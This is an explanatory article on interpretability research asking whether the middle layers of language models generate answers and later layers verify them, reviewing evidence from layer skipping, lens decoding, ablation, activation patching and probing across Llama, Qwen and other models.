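# Do middle layers of language models generate answers and later layers verify them? Evidence from skipping, decoding and ablating layers

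## What layers do, and what it would mean for one to verify an answer

A large language model is a neural network that takes in a text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of it. Most current models are transformers, which process the text in a sequence of steps called layers. Llama 3 8B, an open model from Meta, has 32 layers, and the larger Llama 3 70B has 80. A model's layers share one design, but each has its own numbers, which are set during training, so different layers can end up doing different jobs.

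One account holds that the middle layers produce the answer and the later layers check it. This generate-then-check claim is appealing because people often work that way. Researchers have found cases in which the last layers replace a wrong leading prediction with the right one, but a late change of prediction is weak evidence of a check. Whether late layers check answers matters to engineers, who sometimes remove layers to make a model cheaper to run. If the late ones were its checker, removing them would risk leaving errors uncorrected. Judging the evidence requires some detail about what a layer can read and write, and about how experimenters interfere with it.

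### From tokens to a prediction

The model first splits its text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. For each token it looks up a vector, a list of numbers that runs to thousands of entries in large models. That vector is the starting value of the token's residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds and from which the model finally reads its prediction. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, write out one layer in steps that come to this:

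a(l) = Attention(Norm(h(l)))

m(l) = MLP(Norm(h(l) + a(l)))

h(l+1) = h(l) + a(l) + m(l)

Here h(l) is the residual stream as it enters layer l, and Norm rescales it to keep the numbers in a steady range. The attention part moves information between tokens, using several heads in parallel. For the current token, each head computes a weight for that token and every earlier one, forms a weighted sum of vectors derived from their residual streams, and adds a transformed version of the sum to the current token's stream. The MLP (multilayer perceptron, a small feed-forward network) processes each token separately.

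After the last layer, the model normalises the vector once more and multiplies it by an output matrix, W_U. This gives each vocabulary entry a score, called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. One run through all the layers is called a forward pass. To write a sentence, the model appends the token it has chosen and runs again.

As the last equation shows, layers only add to the residual stream, so the stream at any depth is the sum of the original token vector and every layer's output so far. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) stress this in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. Whatever a layer writes stays in the stream until a later layer writes its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some neurons and heads do this, perhaps to free space for other information. So a late component that subtracts what an earlier one wrote may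 be rejecting an error, or it may just be freeing space.

### Which results a layer can reach

Attention at layer l reads the other tokens' vectors as they enter layer l. It can't read their final vectors, even though the model has already computed those for earlier tokens when it generates text. Fan, Lavril and colleagues (2020) identified this as a limitation in *Addressing Some Limitations of Transformers with Feedback Memory*.

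Suppose layer 20 of a model with layers numbered 0 to 31 computes a result at the fifth token. At the sixth token, only layers 21 to 31 can read that result through attention. If the result first appears in the output of layer 31, no layer at any later token can read it directly. It can then influence later tokens only through the token the model writes, which becomes input to layer 0. This route is narrow because one token from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries at most about 17 bits, as Tirosh, Amos and Geva (2026) calculate in *Pretraining Latent Information Feedback Transformers with Teacher Supervision*.

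The restriction measurably hurts performance. Tirosh and colleagues trained two-layer transformers to track a series of permutations of five objects, where each step depends on the outcome of the one before. After a long training run, the standard model solved series of up to six steps but did no better than chance on those of twelve or more. A model of the same depth, trained for the same number of steps but given its own previous output distribution as an extra input, solved series of every length in its training range, up to sixteen steps.

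Large pretrained models may have the same limit on ordinary questions. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Hopping Too Late*, studied prompts such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is", where the model has to identify John Lennon before it can identify Yoko Ono. In Llama 3 8B, they could first decode the intermediate person at layer 8.9 on average when the model went on to answer correctly, and at layer 11.9 when it failed. They then copied a vector from a later layer into an earlier layer at the same token, so that the layers after the earlier one could use the late result. For up to 66% of the failed questions, some choice of layers produced the right answer. That figure is an upper bound because it uses the best pair of layers for each question, chosen after the fact. The reason for the gain is also disputed. *Layer-Order Inversion* (2026) attributes it to better recall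 of the final answer in the shallow layers, which doesn't require the model to have identified the intermediate person too late.

A layer can respond to a candidate answer only if earlier layers have already produced it. If an answer forms in the middle of the stack, many later layers can act on it before the model writes anything, but almost none can if it forms two layers from the top. Models could therefore generate an answer and then check it, as the claim proposes, but whether they do is an empirical question.

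### How experimenters test a layer

The most direct test is layer skipping. Csordás and colleagues run a prompt once and record the residual stream, then run it again with layer s replaced by the identity, so that h(s+1) = h(s). For every later layer l they compare its contribution c(l) = h(l+1) − h(l) with its contribution c′(l) in the altered run:

relative change = ‖c(l) − c′(l)‖ / ‖c(l)‖

A value near zero means that skipping layer s barely changes what layer l does. They also compare the output probabilities of the two runs. This is a separate measure, since a layer can affect the output without any later layer depending on it. In a variant, they skip the layer only at tokens up to some point in the text and measure the effect only on the tokens after it. This separates a layer's use for the current prediction from its use for later ones.

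Early decoding leaves the run alone and asks what the model would predict if it ended at a given layer. The simplest version, the logit lens, applies the model's own output step to an intermediate vector:

logit lens = softmax(W_U Norm(h(l)))

Decoding h(l) directly amounts to setting the additions of all later layers to zero, as *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) points out, so it is closely related to skipping those layers. It works badly where a model's intermediate layers store information in different directions from those the output matrix uses. The tuned lens corrects for this by decoding A(l)h(l) + b(l) instead, where the matrix A(l) and offset b(l) for each layer are trained to bring the decoded prediction as close as possible to the model's final one.

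A lens that has learned to predict the final answer may find it before the model has computed it. According to *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), the tuned lens decodes more accurately than the logit lens but is less reliable for telling when a computation has finished. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) relays the criticism that, on prompts with an unstated intermediate step, the tuned lens tends to skip that step and show the final answer.

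*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026) introduced a newer method, the Jacobian lens, which is based on causal effects. It measures how a tiny change to an intermediate vector h(l) shifts the final vector, averages this over a thousand prompts to get a matrix J(l), and decodes h(l) as softmax(W_U Norm(J(l)h(l))). The top words are those the vector tends to make the model produce across many contexts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, contrasts this method with the older lenses, which mainly estimate the next token.

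Ablation means removing part of a model and testing what the model can no longer do. Experimenters replace a component's output with zeros or, less arbitrarily, with its average over many texts. Skipping a layer is the same as replacing everything the layer adds with zeros. A large drop in performance shows that the model was relying on the component in that run. A small drop is harder to interpret, because other components sometimes partly compensate for the missing one. A whole layer may also be the wrong unit to study. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* cites work suggesting that some representations span several layers.

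Activation patching is more selective than ablation because it replaces an activation with another value instead of deleting it. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The experimenter runs one prompt and saves its activations, then runs the other with a chosen activation overwritten by the saved one, and measures the scores for Rome and Paris. Patching an activation from a clean run into a corrupted one tests whether that activation is enough to restore the answer, and the reverse patch tests whether the clean run's answer depends on it. These tests can disagree when either of two heads can do the job alone, because restoring one head brings back the answer but breaking one changes nothing.

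The usual yardstick is the difference between two logits, here written LD. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, normalise it like this:

patching effect = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

With a clean difference of +3, a corrupted one of −3 and a patched one of +1.5, the effect is 4.5/6, or 0.75. Zhang and Nanda prefer this measure to the plain probability of the right answer, which can miss components that work against that answer. Someone looking for components that check answers would want to find these.

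Zhang and Nanda also found that the results depend heavily on how the prompt is corrupted. An earlier study had located factual recall in the early-to-middle MLPs of GPT-2 XL by adding random noise to the subject of the sentence. Zhang and Nanda saw a clear peak around layer 16 when they added noise, but it almost disappeared when they swapped in another real subject instead. Any claim that the middle layers perform a task therefore needs to include the intervention used to test it.

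The last method is probing. A researcher records activations on many labelled examples, such as right and wrong answers, and trains a small classifier to tell the labels apart, typically p = σ(w·h(l) + b), where σ squeezes a score into the range from 0 to 1. High accuracy on new examples shows that the information is present at that layer, but not that the model uses it. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) stresses this distinction. For example, a probe could detect a wrong answer at layer 25 even if no later layer uses that information.

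### Three uses of the word "verification"

Researchers use "verify" and similar words for at least three processes, and results about one often get mixed up with claims about another.

In the loosest sense, verifying means revising a prediction within a forward pass. Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, decoded every layer of four open models with the tuned lens. In Pythia-6.9B, more than 75% of the top predictions after the first layer came from the ten most common tokens in English Wikipedia, and almost 80% of those early predictions had changed by the final layer. They describe this process as guessing and then refining. But the first layer has gathered very little context, and replacing "the" with "Paris" once the context arrives is part of making the prediction and doesn't require judging the earlier guess.

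In a second process, the model judges an answer that is already in the text, whether a user or the model itself wrote it. The answer is then part of the input, so every layer has access to its tokens from the start. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* includes an example in which Claude Sonnet 4.5, an Anthropic model, processes code with a bug in it, and the Jacobian lens reveals the bug at intermediate layers. One example is limited evidence, but it shows that signs of error detection can appear before the final layers.

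The third meaning of "verify" comes from fast decoding, where a draft model that uses less compute, sometimes the full model with layers skipped, proposes several tokens and the full model accepts or replaces them. *A rigor-matched audit of periodic-step layer skipping for efficient llm inference* (2026) gives the standard rule, in which the full model accepts a token with probability min(1, p_full/p_draft). This makes the output follow the full model's distribution exactly. The rule doesn't test whether a token is correct, so if the full model is confidently wrong, a draft with the same mistake passes.

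According to the generate-then-check claim, the check happens inside a single forward pass, where the evidence mostly shows revision. But the idea of checking comes from the judging of written answers. To support the claim, an experiment has to show something like judgement of an answer that the model has not yet written.

### What the claim predicts

If middle layers generate answers and later layers verify them, the answer should be present by the middle layers. Early decoding should be able to recover it, and patching should show that it drives the output. Gupta and colleagues ran a patching test on Pythia-6.9B. They took the vector at the answer position while the model was classifying the sentiment of a sentence, and patched it into a run on a multiple-choice exam question. When they patched it in at early layers, it had little effect, and the model still answered with A, B, C or D.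 From a certain depth on, the model answered the exam question with "positive" or "negative". This shows that the vector determines the kind of answer by that depth, but the claim also requires it to determine which answer the model gives.

The claim also needs a boundary between "middle" and "later" layers, and researchers have not agreed on one. Csordás and colleagues see a change of behaviour around the halfway point. Deng (2026), in *Wrong Before Right*, looks for wrong intermediate answers between 25% and 90% of the depth and weakens only the last 15% of layers. Someone who chose the boundary after seeing the data could make the claim fit many different results.

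If later layers verify answers, removing them should also leave most answers unchanged but let more errors through. If most answers become wrong, those layers helped generate them, and if nothing changes, they did no checking that mattered. Average accuracy is a poor measure of this because a verifier helps only on questions that the generator gets wrong. Deng scaled the contribution of the last 15% of layers down to zero in a 7-billion-parameter model, and accuracy on sentences with negations and similar reversals fell only from 0.98 to 0.95. The failures were mostly on items where the middle layers had leaned towards the wrong answer. This fits the prediction well, but it would fit equally well if the late layers added knowledge that hard items need, regardless of what the middle layers had proposed.

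The remaining prediction is that what the later layers add depends on the candidate answer they receive. This prediction separates those two readings, but it is the hardest of the three to test. A small worked example shows why testing the other two is not enough.

### A toy example with answer margins

In the earlier example, "The Colosseum is in", Rome is the right answer and Paris is the wrong one. The answer margin is the logit of Rome minus the logit of Paris, so it is positive when Rome has the higher logit. Because the residual stream is a sum, each group of layers contributes a share of the final margin, which researchers calculate by applying the output matrix to that group's contribution alone. *Summing Up the Facts* (2024) and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) both describe this method, called direct logit attribution. The shares add up exactly to the margin only if the final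 normalisation is held fixed, as it is in this example.

In model A the early layers add −0.5 to the margin, the middle layers +2.0 and the late layers +1.0, so the running margin goes from −0.5 to +1.5 to +2.5. Rome is ahead after the middle layers, and the late layers increase its lead. In model B the early and middle layers together add −1.5, which puts a wrong answer ahead, and the late layers reverse this by adding +2.5, for a final margin of +1.0.

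One ordinary run of each model is not enough to show whether its late layers verify the answer. Model B's late layers appear to do so, but they might add +2.5 in favour of Rome whatever input they receive, because they store the fact about the Colosseum and the middle layers do not. They would then be generating a second answer that outweighs the first. Model A's late layers might be confirming Rome after testing it, or they might boost whichever city is already ahead.

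So the experimenter has to change the candidate. Suppose the margin on reaching the late layers is +1.5 in one run (Rome leads) and, after an intervention on the same prompt, −1.5 in another (Paris leads). Four kinds of late layers would give these results:

| What the late layers do | They add when Rome leads | Final margin | They add when Paris leads | Final margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Push for Rome regardless | +1.0 | +2.5 | +1.0 | −0.5 |
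| Strengthen the leader | +1.0 | +2.5 | −1.0 | −2.5 |
| Weaken the leader | −1.0 | +0.5 | +1.0 | −0.5 |
| Support Rome, overturn Paris | +1.0 | +2.5 | +2.5 | +1.0 |

Late layers that always push for Rome fail the third prediction, because their contribution doesn't change with the candidate. Layers that strengthen or weaken the leading candidate pass it, but they aren't checking the answer, because their contribution depends on which city is ahead and not on whether that city is correct. A contribution that changes with the candidate is therefore necessary for a check but not sufficient. Only the last row has the right pattern, and even that should be tested by changing the question while keeping the candidate. For "The Louvre is in", a layer that checks answers should not suppress Paris, whereas a layer that is merely biased against Paris still would.

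It is difficult to make this change cleanly. If the experimenter copies the whole middle-layer vector from the Louvre prompt, it carries information about the Louvre along with the answer Paris, and late layers that compare the two may detect no mismatch. The patch should change the candidate answer and leave the rest of the vector as it was. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a patch of roughly this kind, which swaps a vector's components along the directions for two words and keeps everything at right angles to those directions. Heimersheim and Nanda describe another refinement, path patching, in which the altered value reaches only one chosen later component. An experimenter can use it to test whether a late head responds to the candidate directly, boosting or cancelling it, or whether the change reaches the head through other components.

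## Skipping layers in Llama 3.1 70B

Csordás and colleagues skipped layers in Llama 3.1 70B to find out whether a deep model uses its extra layers to build on intermediate results or just spreads the same work over more and smaller steps. They were not looking for verification, but their experiments bear on the generate-then-check claim because they measured how much the later half of the model depends on what comes before it, and how much anything else depends on the later half.

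Most of their results come from ten random problems in GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths word problems. They chose maths because earlier work found that removing layers hurts performance on maths more than on most other tasks. They repeated the main tests on the 8B and 405B versions of Llama 3.1 and the 8B, 14B and 32B versions of Alibaba's Qwen 3.

### A change at the middle of the stack

Before skipping any layers, they measured the size of each layer's addition relative to the residual stream it enters, ‖a(l) + m(l)‖ / ‖h(l)‖. In the 80-layer model, this ratio stays fairly steady through the first half, drops sharply around the middle, especially for the attention parts, and rises again only in the last few layers.

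Some decline would happen in any model of this design. If every layer added a vector of the same length at right angles to all the earlier ones, the stream's length would grow with the square root of depth, and the ratio would be about 0.16 at layer 40 and 0.11 at layer 80. Training could offset this by giving later layers larger weights, but most training recipes penalise large weights. The square-root curve is smooth, though, so it doesn't explain a sudden drop halfway through the layers.

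The direction of the additions changes at the same place. Csordás and colleagues measured it with the cosine similarity between a layer's addition and the stream:

cos(l) = (a(l) + m(l)) · h(l) / (‖a(l) + m(l)‖ ‖h(l)‖)

A positive similarity means the layer strengthens what the stream already holds, a negative one means it removes some of it, and zero means it writes in a new direction. In Llama 3.1 70B, the similarity starts near zero, is positive for a while, and then stays mostly negative until the middle, where it abruptly turns positive. Most of the erasing therefore happens in the first half. If late layers used much of their capacity to remove wrong candidates, we would expect them to erase more, although an average over all tokens could hide a few such cases. The measure also misses new information that a layer writes while it strengthens or erases old information.

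### Current and future tokens

For the skipping test, they compared a normal run with one that left out a layer. They measured the relative change in each later layer's contribution and took the maximum over all tokens and prompts. They used the maximum rather than an average because some late layers might matter only rarely, when a problem needs a long computation. For the output, they took the maximum of ‖y − y′‖, where y and y′ are the two runs' next-token probabilities.

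Skipping a layer in the first half of the model changed what many later layers added. Skipping one in the second half had much less effect on what later layers added, but changed the output probabilities about as much. The late layers therefore seem to work largely in parallel, each adding something needed for the prediction without relying much on what the others added.

To test whether computation at later tokens depends on these layers' output at earlier ones, they skipped each layer only up to a randomly chosen position. The text was the same with and without the skip, so a change could reach the later tokens only through attention to the earlier ones. Skipping layers in the second half of the model hardly changed later computation, except for a few layers at the very top. It also changed later predictions much less than skipping layers in the first half did.

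In the abstract, Csordás and colleagues write that skipping late layers has a "much smaller effect on future computations and output predictions", but in the body they call the same layers "equally important for the output predictions". These statements are compatible because the first holds for predictions at later tokens, while the second comes from the test on all tokens, including the one the model is predicting while the layer is skipped.

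The description "equally important" rests on each layer's maximum score across tokens, so a layer can score high because skipping it ruins the prediction on a single token. The result therefore doesn't show that late layers matter as much as early ones on a typical token. The score is also the same whether skipping the layer ruins a right prediction or a wrong one, so it can't show whether more errors get through without the late layers, as the generate-then-check claim predicts.

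The independence of the late layers is more informative. If layer 50 proposed an answer and layer 60 checked it, skipping layer 50 should change what layer 60 adds, but such effects were generally weak. This is evidence against a proposer and a checker that are both in the second half. A late layer could still check an answer spread over many layers, since removing one contribution out of twenty might leave the answer almost intact. It could also check something the first half had already produced.

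The rule that "the first half computes and the second half refines" does not fit Qwen 3 32B, although its late layers do have less effect on later predictions, as in the other models. Its early layers hardly build on each other's results from previous tokens. Integration across tokens starts around layer 40, and a single layer then gathers most of the information from the earlier text.

### Why refinement is weaker than verification

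Csordás and colleagues applied the logit lens at every layer to find out what the second half of the model was doing. They compared each layer's decoded prediction with the final one using the KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical, and the overlap between their five most probable tokens. The divergence began to fall and the overlap began to rise at about the depth where the layers' contributions shrink and the cosine similarity changes sign. They concluded from this that the second half mainly refines the probability distribution for the current token.

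Late layers can move the decoded prediction closer to the final one without checking anything. Suppose the right answer to a problem is 18, but the middle layers give 17 a probability of 0.4 and the late layers raise it to 0.9. The decoded prediction moves closer to the final one, just as it would if the final answer were 18. Both measures use the model's own final prediction as their target, so they must reach perfect agreement at the last layer even when the model is wrong.

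A model can also refine its predictions without checking whether they are true. In pretraining, it learns to match how often each token follows a given text. After "The Colosseum is in", the words "Rome", "the" and "central" are all plausible, and shifting probability among them can improve the match without testing where the Colosseum is. Csordás and colleagues find it surprising, and apparently wasteful, that a model would use half its layers for this, because most practical tasks depend only on the few most probable tokens.

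### Harder problems and deeper models

If models built up answers step by step within a forward pass, harder problems should push useful work into later layers. Csordás and colleagues tested this with a depth score, the average layer number weighted by importance:

d = Σ l·e(l) / Σ e(l)

Here e(l) is the effect of skipping layer l on later tokens. They computed the score on 20 examples for each difficulty level of MATH, a collection of hard maths problems, and for each number of reasoning steps in MQuAKE, a set of multi-hop questions. The score did not rise with difficulty or with the number of steps. In a separate test on Llama 3.1 8B, they replaced one token's vector at a time with an uninformative average. In a short arithmetic problem, every token remained important until about the middle of the model, and the tokens for later steps did not stay important longer than those for earlier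 steps.

They also asked whether a deeper model does anything that a shallower one doesn't. They trained a linear map from every layer of Qwen 2.5 1.5B, which has 28 layers, to every layer of Qwen 2.5 14B, which has 48, and measured how well each map predicted the larger model's residual stream. The best matches were between layers at the same relative depth. For example, a layer halfway up the small model best predicted one halfway up the large model. This suggests that the larger model spreads similar processing over more layers. But they compared only one pair of models, and a good linear match doesn't show what the unpredicted part of the residual stream does.

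*Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (Curth, Lawrence and colleagues, 2026) found some sensitivity to difficulty in a more controlled experiment. The models read short family stories that required them to combine between two and ten relationships. Each story ended with a phrase such as "Therefore, Elizabeth is Michael's", so that the answer was a single token. In Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and some other larger models, accuracy under the logit lens rose several layers earlier for short chains of relationships than for long ones. Most smaller models showed no such difference. Activation patching also indicated that models generally used more layers to combine information across tokens as the chains grew longer.

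In almost all the models in this experiment, the last layers did not just confirm the answer. The probability of the family words dipped near the top, and the distribution spread out again after having narrowed. Curth and colleagues suggest that this may make the model's confidence better calibrated. The extreme case was Phi-4-Reasoning, a Microsoft model, whose decoded accuracy on ten-step stories reached up to 50% at intermediate layers and fell to 10% at the last one, where the top token was often a blank line to fill in. The researchers suspect that the plain-text prompt partly caused this, because the model's later training had used a particular chat format. Even so, the late layers clearly made the prediction more like expected text while making the answer worse.

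How a model uses its depth also depends on its training. When Curth and colleagues trained every weight of GPT-2 and Pythia models on the stories, accuracy on harder stories rose in later layers, most clearly in the larger models. Accuracy rose at similar depths for stories of all lengths when they trained only small additions to the attention parts. Csordás and colleagues found that deeper steps used more layers in small models trained from scratch on arithmetic, but fine-tuning Llama 3.2 3B on arithmetic had only a marginal effect.

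In *Do Depth-Grown Models Overcome the Curse of Depth?*, Kapl, Angelis and colleagues (2025) grew models during training. They started with a few layers and repeatedly inserted copies of the middle ones until the model had 1.7 billion parameters. On a variable-assignment task, a conventionally trained model came close to its final accuracy by layer 18, whereas the grown models kept improving up to the last layer. Skipping late layers also hurt the grown models more. The better of the two growing methods scored 18.6% on maths word problems, against 13.8% for conventional training. Stacking layers therefore doesn't inevitably produce late layers that contribute little to later computation.

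### Effective depth in reasoning models

Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025), in *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, repeated the skipping and decoding tests on Qwen2.5 models of 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. The skipping results looked much the same at every size, with layers in the second half having far less influence on later computation. The models included versions trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model. One might most expect a change in reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer.

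To compare models numerically, they defined effective depth as the layer where some measure crosses a threshold, and divided it by the total number of layers. The table gives their GSM8K results, with the base model before the slash and its reasoning version after it.

| Model size | Cosine similarity turns positive | KL divergence falls below half its maximum | Top-five overlap passes 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
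| 1.5B | 0.61 / 0.61 | 0.82 / 0.07 | 0.86 / 0.86 |
| 7B | 0.43 / 0.61 | 0.86 / 0.89 | 0.89 / 0.93 |
| 14B | 0.65 / 0.65 | 0.85 / 0.83 | 0.96 / 0.94 |
| 32B | 0.73 / 0.67 | 0.91 / 0.88 | 0.94 / 0.92 |

The scores do not consistently increase from base to reasoning model. Hu and colleagues infer that the reasoning models' better results come from using a longer text rather than from deeper processing at each token. The 0.07 is a reason to doubt the method, though, because the same 1.5B reasoning model scored 0.89 by the same measure on competition maths. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their measures, particularly the two based on the logit lens, are somewhat unstable.

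They also report that effective depth is largely the same for easy and hard tasks. In their figures for all three 14B versions, however, the change of sign came slightly later, by three to five layers, on GSM8K than on HellaSwag, an easier test of everyday language understanding. It came no later on the much harder competition problems than on GSM8K, so the kind of text may explain the shift better than difficulty does. Curth and colleagues object that averages over many answer tokens could hide real differences. *Do Agents Think Deeper?*, a study of larger models on multi-step agent tasks, uses the same three measures but counts only the last change of sign that persists, which avoids confusion with the early positive phase.

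Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for its results on practice problems, may have a different effect from training on another model's reasoning. *Depth-Entropy Guided Sampling for Training-Free LLM Reasoning* (2026) compares the entropy, or spread, of predictions at each layer. In the 28-layer Qwen2.5-Math-7B, entropy fell below 2.5 nats (equivalent to an even choice among about 12 tokens) by layer 10. In a version trained with reinforcement learning, it stayed above 5 nats (about 150 tokens) until somewhere between layers 15 and 20. DeepSeek-Math-7B showed the same contrast. Later narrowing does not prove deeper computation, and it may leave fewer layers in which to check a finished answer.

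The term "effective depth" also has a quite different use. Gahtan, Galil and Bronstein (2026), in *The Residual Stream's Effective Depth*, calculate it from ρ(k), the average similarity between residual streams k layers apart, in a model with L layers:

D = L / (1 + 2 Σ (1 − k/L) ρ(k)), summed over k from 1 to L − 1

D equals L if the streams at different depths are unrelated and 1 if they are all alike. For models with at least 7 billion parameters and 32 to 64 layers, it was between 1.15 and 2.30. Gahtan and colleagues warn against reading a low value as evidence of unused layers. D is low mostly because each layer adds to the stream. The stream after 41 layers, for example, is the stream after 40 plus what layer 41 added, so even layers that write in completely unrelated directions give D = 2L/(L + 1), which is always below 2. Fifteen of the sixteen models fell below this value, largely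 because different layers' additions resemble each other.

*From Words to Amino Acids* (2026) applies the same skipping test to models of protein sequences and finds that, in those with at least 150 million parameters, many late layers can be skipped with little effect on computation at other positions. These models don't answer questions, so the pattern they share with language models probably doesn't come from checking answers.

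### The search for verifying layers

No layer-skipping study appears to have identified one set of layers that produces answers and another that verifies them. The closest result is from Gupta and colleagues, who find that models answering multiple-choice questions gather the available options by the middle layers and choose among them later. But choosing an option is part of producing the answer, and it doesn't require a separate check.

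Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal (2026), in *The Hard Decision Layer*, describe an even sharper division, though they used the logit lens rather than skipping layers. They tracked the scores of the answer letters in four models, with 100 questions from each of four datasets. In Llama 3.1 8B, the eventual answer usually jumped up the ranking at layer 18 of 32. On a test of common sense, accuracy rose from 24% to 63% at that layer, and the remaining layers brought it to 80%. In Qwen3 4B, accuracy jumped from 26% to 87% at layer 25 and ended at 86%.

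Many answers were readable just past halfway through Llama's layers, which partly fits the prediction that an answer is present by the middle layers. In Granite 3.3 2B, an IBM model, the jump came at about 80% of the depth. Llama's later gain could come from layers that correct wrong choices or, equally, from layers that finish the choice on harder questions. Qwen's late layers barely changed overall accuracy, which is hard to reconcile with effective checking unless the checking introduced about as many errors as it removed.

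Skipping experiments also haven't shown that late layers catch errors in particular. *Skip a Layer or Loop It?* reports that 71.9% of the inputs a model already solved could also be solved with fewer layer runs, but the search chose a separate route for each input and could skip or repeat layers. This shows that many layers are dispensable on a given question, but not that those layers were checking the answer.

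The remaining prediction is that late layers respond to the particular candidate answer they receive. Csordás and colleagues showed that skipping a middle layer changes what late layers add, so late layers depend on the middle ones. But skipping a layer removes everything it would have written, including facts, grammar and any candidate answer, so the test can't show which of these the late layers were responding to.

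## Reading the answer out of intermediate layers

If the middle layers generate answers, researchers should usually be able to read the model's final answer from those layers. They often can for simple factual questions. For sums, researchers using the logit lens can read the answer only near the last layer. On every task, the depth at which the answer becomes readable depends partly on the method used to read it.

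### Collecting options and choosing one

Gupta and colleagues applied the tuned lens to GPT-2 XL, Pythia-6.9B, Llama 2 7B and Llama 3 8B while the models continued Wikipedia passages cut off at random points. The ten most common tokens dominated Pythia's predictions after the first layer but made up only about a third of its final predictions. Later layers replaced roughly 60–80% of the tokens that ranked first early on. When the token ranked first after the first layer was not among the thousand most common, later layers replaced it almost every time.

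Some of these early guesses may come from the lens rather than the model. The logit lens shows nearly the reverse pattern, with rare tokens leading in the early layers, which Gupta and colleagues attribute to poor decoding. As a check, they trained a tuned lens in which "the" had a thousandth of its usual influence on training, and "the" was still the second most frequent early prediction. That makes a simple training bias less likely. But they explain the common tokens as the best guess when context is missing, and a lens trained to match the final output would also do best by returning common words when a vector contains little information.

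Their multiple-choice study is closer to the generate-then-check claim, because the model has a question to answer. It covered MMLU (exam questions with options A to D), sentiment classification, judging whether one sentence follows from another, and spotting paraphrases. Each prompt began with four worked examples, and the researchers tracked the average rank of every valid option through the layers. The valid options rose to the top ranks in the first half of the model, and the model chose among them in the second half. On MMLU the leading letter kept changing, and the middle layers tended to favour A. On the sentiment task, "positive" stayed ahead on average until the last layer.

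These default preferences can make later layers look as if they are checking an answer. Suppose the right option is C, but the middle layers rank A first on most questions regardless of content. When the late layers rank C first, they seem to reject a wrong answer, although the model had not yet worked out any answer. Researchers studying whether late layers overturn wrong intermediate answers have to rule out this explanation.

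The patching test, which moved vectors from the sentiment task into MMLU, supports the division into two phases without relying on a lens. As the patch moved to later layers, the output switched from letters to sentiment labels. In three of the four models, the switch came at about the depth where the tuned lens first ranked all the valid options above every other token. In Llama 3 8B, the lens put the transition too late because "neutral" and lower-case letters took some of the top ranks.

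To find out when a model chooses a letter, an experimenter could patch between two MMLU questions with different answers and see from which layer the first question's letter carries over to the second. The evidence so far suggests that the model chooses an option in the second half of its layers, where it should be checking an answer if the claim is right.

### Sums that appear near the top

Arithmetic fits the claim worse. In *Addition in Four Movements*, Yan (2025) gave Llama 3 8B Instruct 1,000 problems that each add two three-digit numbers to get a three-digit sum. Under the logit lens, the correct sum first ranked top between layers 23 and 31 of this 32-layer model. Yan reports in the results section that this happened most often at layer 30, for 45.4% of the problems, but gives layer 28 in the analysis section. Layer 30 is more credible because Yan gives the share of problems for it.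 Either way, few layers remain in which the model could check a finished sum.

Probes detect part of the answer earlier than the logit lens does. Yan trained linear probes to tell apart ten neighbouring sums, such as 500 to 509, and their accuracy was close to 100% from layer 19 onwards. But the sums in such a range differ only in their last digit, so a probe could identify the sum from that digit alone. Separate probes for the hundreds, tens and units digits became reliably accurate only after layer 28, though they had fewer training examples, which may have lowered their accuracy. The model probably has some of the sum well before the logit lens can read it, but these probes don't show that it has the whole sum by layer 19. Yan also cautions that they don't show whether the model uses the information they detect.

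Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2026), in *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs*, found a similar delay in GPT-NeoX-20B, an open model with 44 layers. They used only numbers up to 520, so that each was a single token, and decoded the residual stream after every attention part and MLP. In the harder additions, the correct result emerged around layers 35 to 40, and its probability rose sharply at the last layer. When the operands and the result were all below 100, it emerged as early as layer 26 and became the top prediction around layers 32 to 34. These depths come from averages over all prompts, including the 21% of harder additions that the model got wrong.

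Baeumel and colleagues also tested GPT-2 XL, but it solved only 8% of the easier additions and none of the harder ones, so its results can't show when a correct sum appears. The evidence that correct sums appear late therefore comes only from GPT-NeoX-20B.

The information needed for the sum reaches the answer position much earlier. Replacing the attention output at layer 14 with the output from a matching subtraction lowered the probability of the correct sum by more than 30%. So the operator reaches that position by about a third of the model's depth, but the result becomes readable only about twenty layers later. The simplest explanation is that the layers in between compute the sum and the last ones finish it, which would mean the late layers are still generating the answer. A model may detect an error in a written calculation at an earlier layer, but in that case the text already contains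 the answer.

### Facts that appear around the middle

The best support for an answer in the middle layers comes from factual questions. Rana (2026), in *The Shape of Wisdom*, asked four open models about 2,256 facts that shared just 62 answers: countries, cities, languages and sports. For each answer a and each layer, Rana averaged the vectors of all the training questions to which the model gave that answer:

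c(a) = (1/|Q(a)|) Σ h(q), summed over the questions q in Q(a)

The result is the answer's centroid. Rana then measured how often the vectors for questions about other people, places and films were closest to the centroid of the answer the model then gave. In Llama 3.1 8B, this share jumped from 32% at layer 14 to 71% at layer 15, and peaked at 94% in a later layer. In the other three models, the share also jumped within one layer, 62% to 71% of the way through their layers.

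Rana also tested whether the model uses these positions. For questions that the model had answered wrongly, Rana shifted the vector from the centroid of the given answer towards that of the right one:

h′ = h + c(right) − c(given)

At 90% of the depth, this shift produced the right answer in 83–97% of cases, depending on the model, while random shifts of the same length did so in 2–4%. Before the jump, the shifts almost never worked. Their smaller size doesn't explain this, because shifts of similar relative size had some success after the jump.

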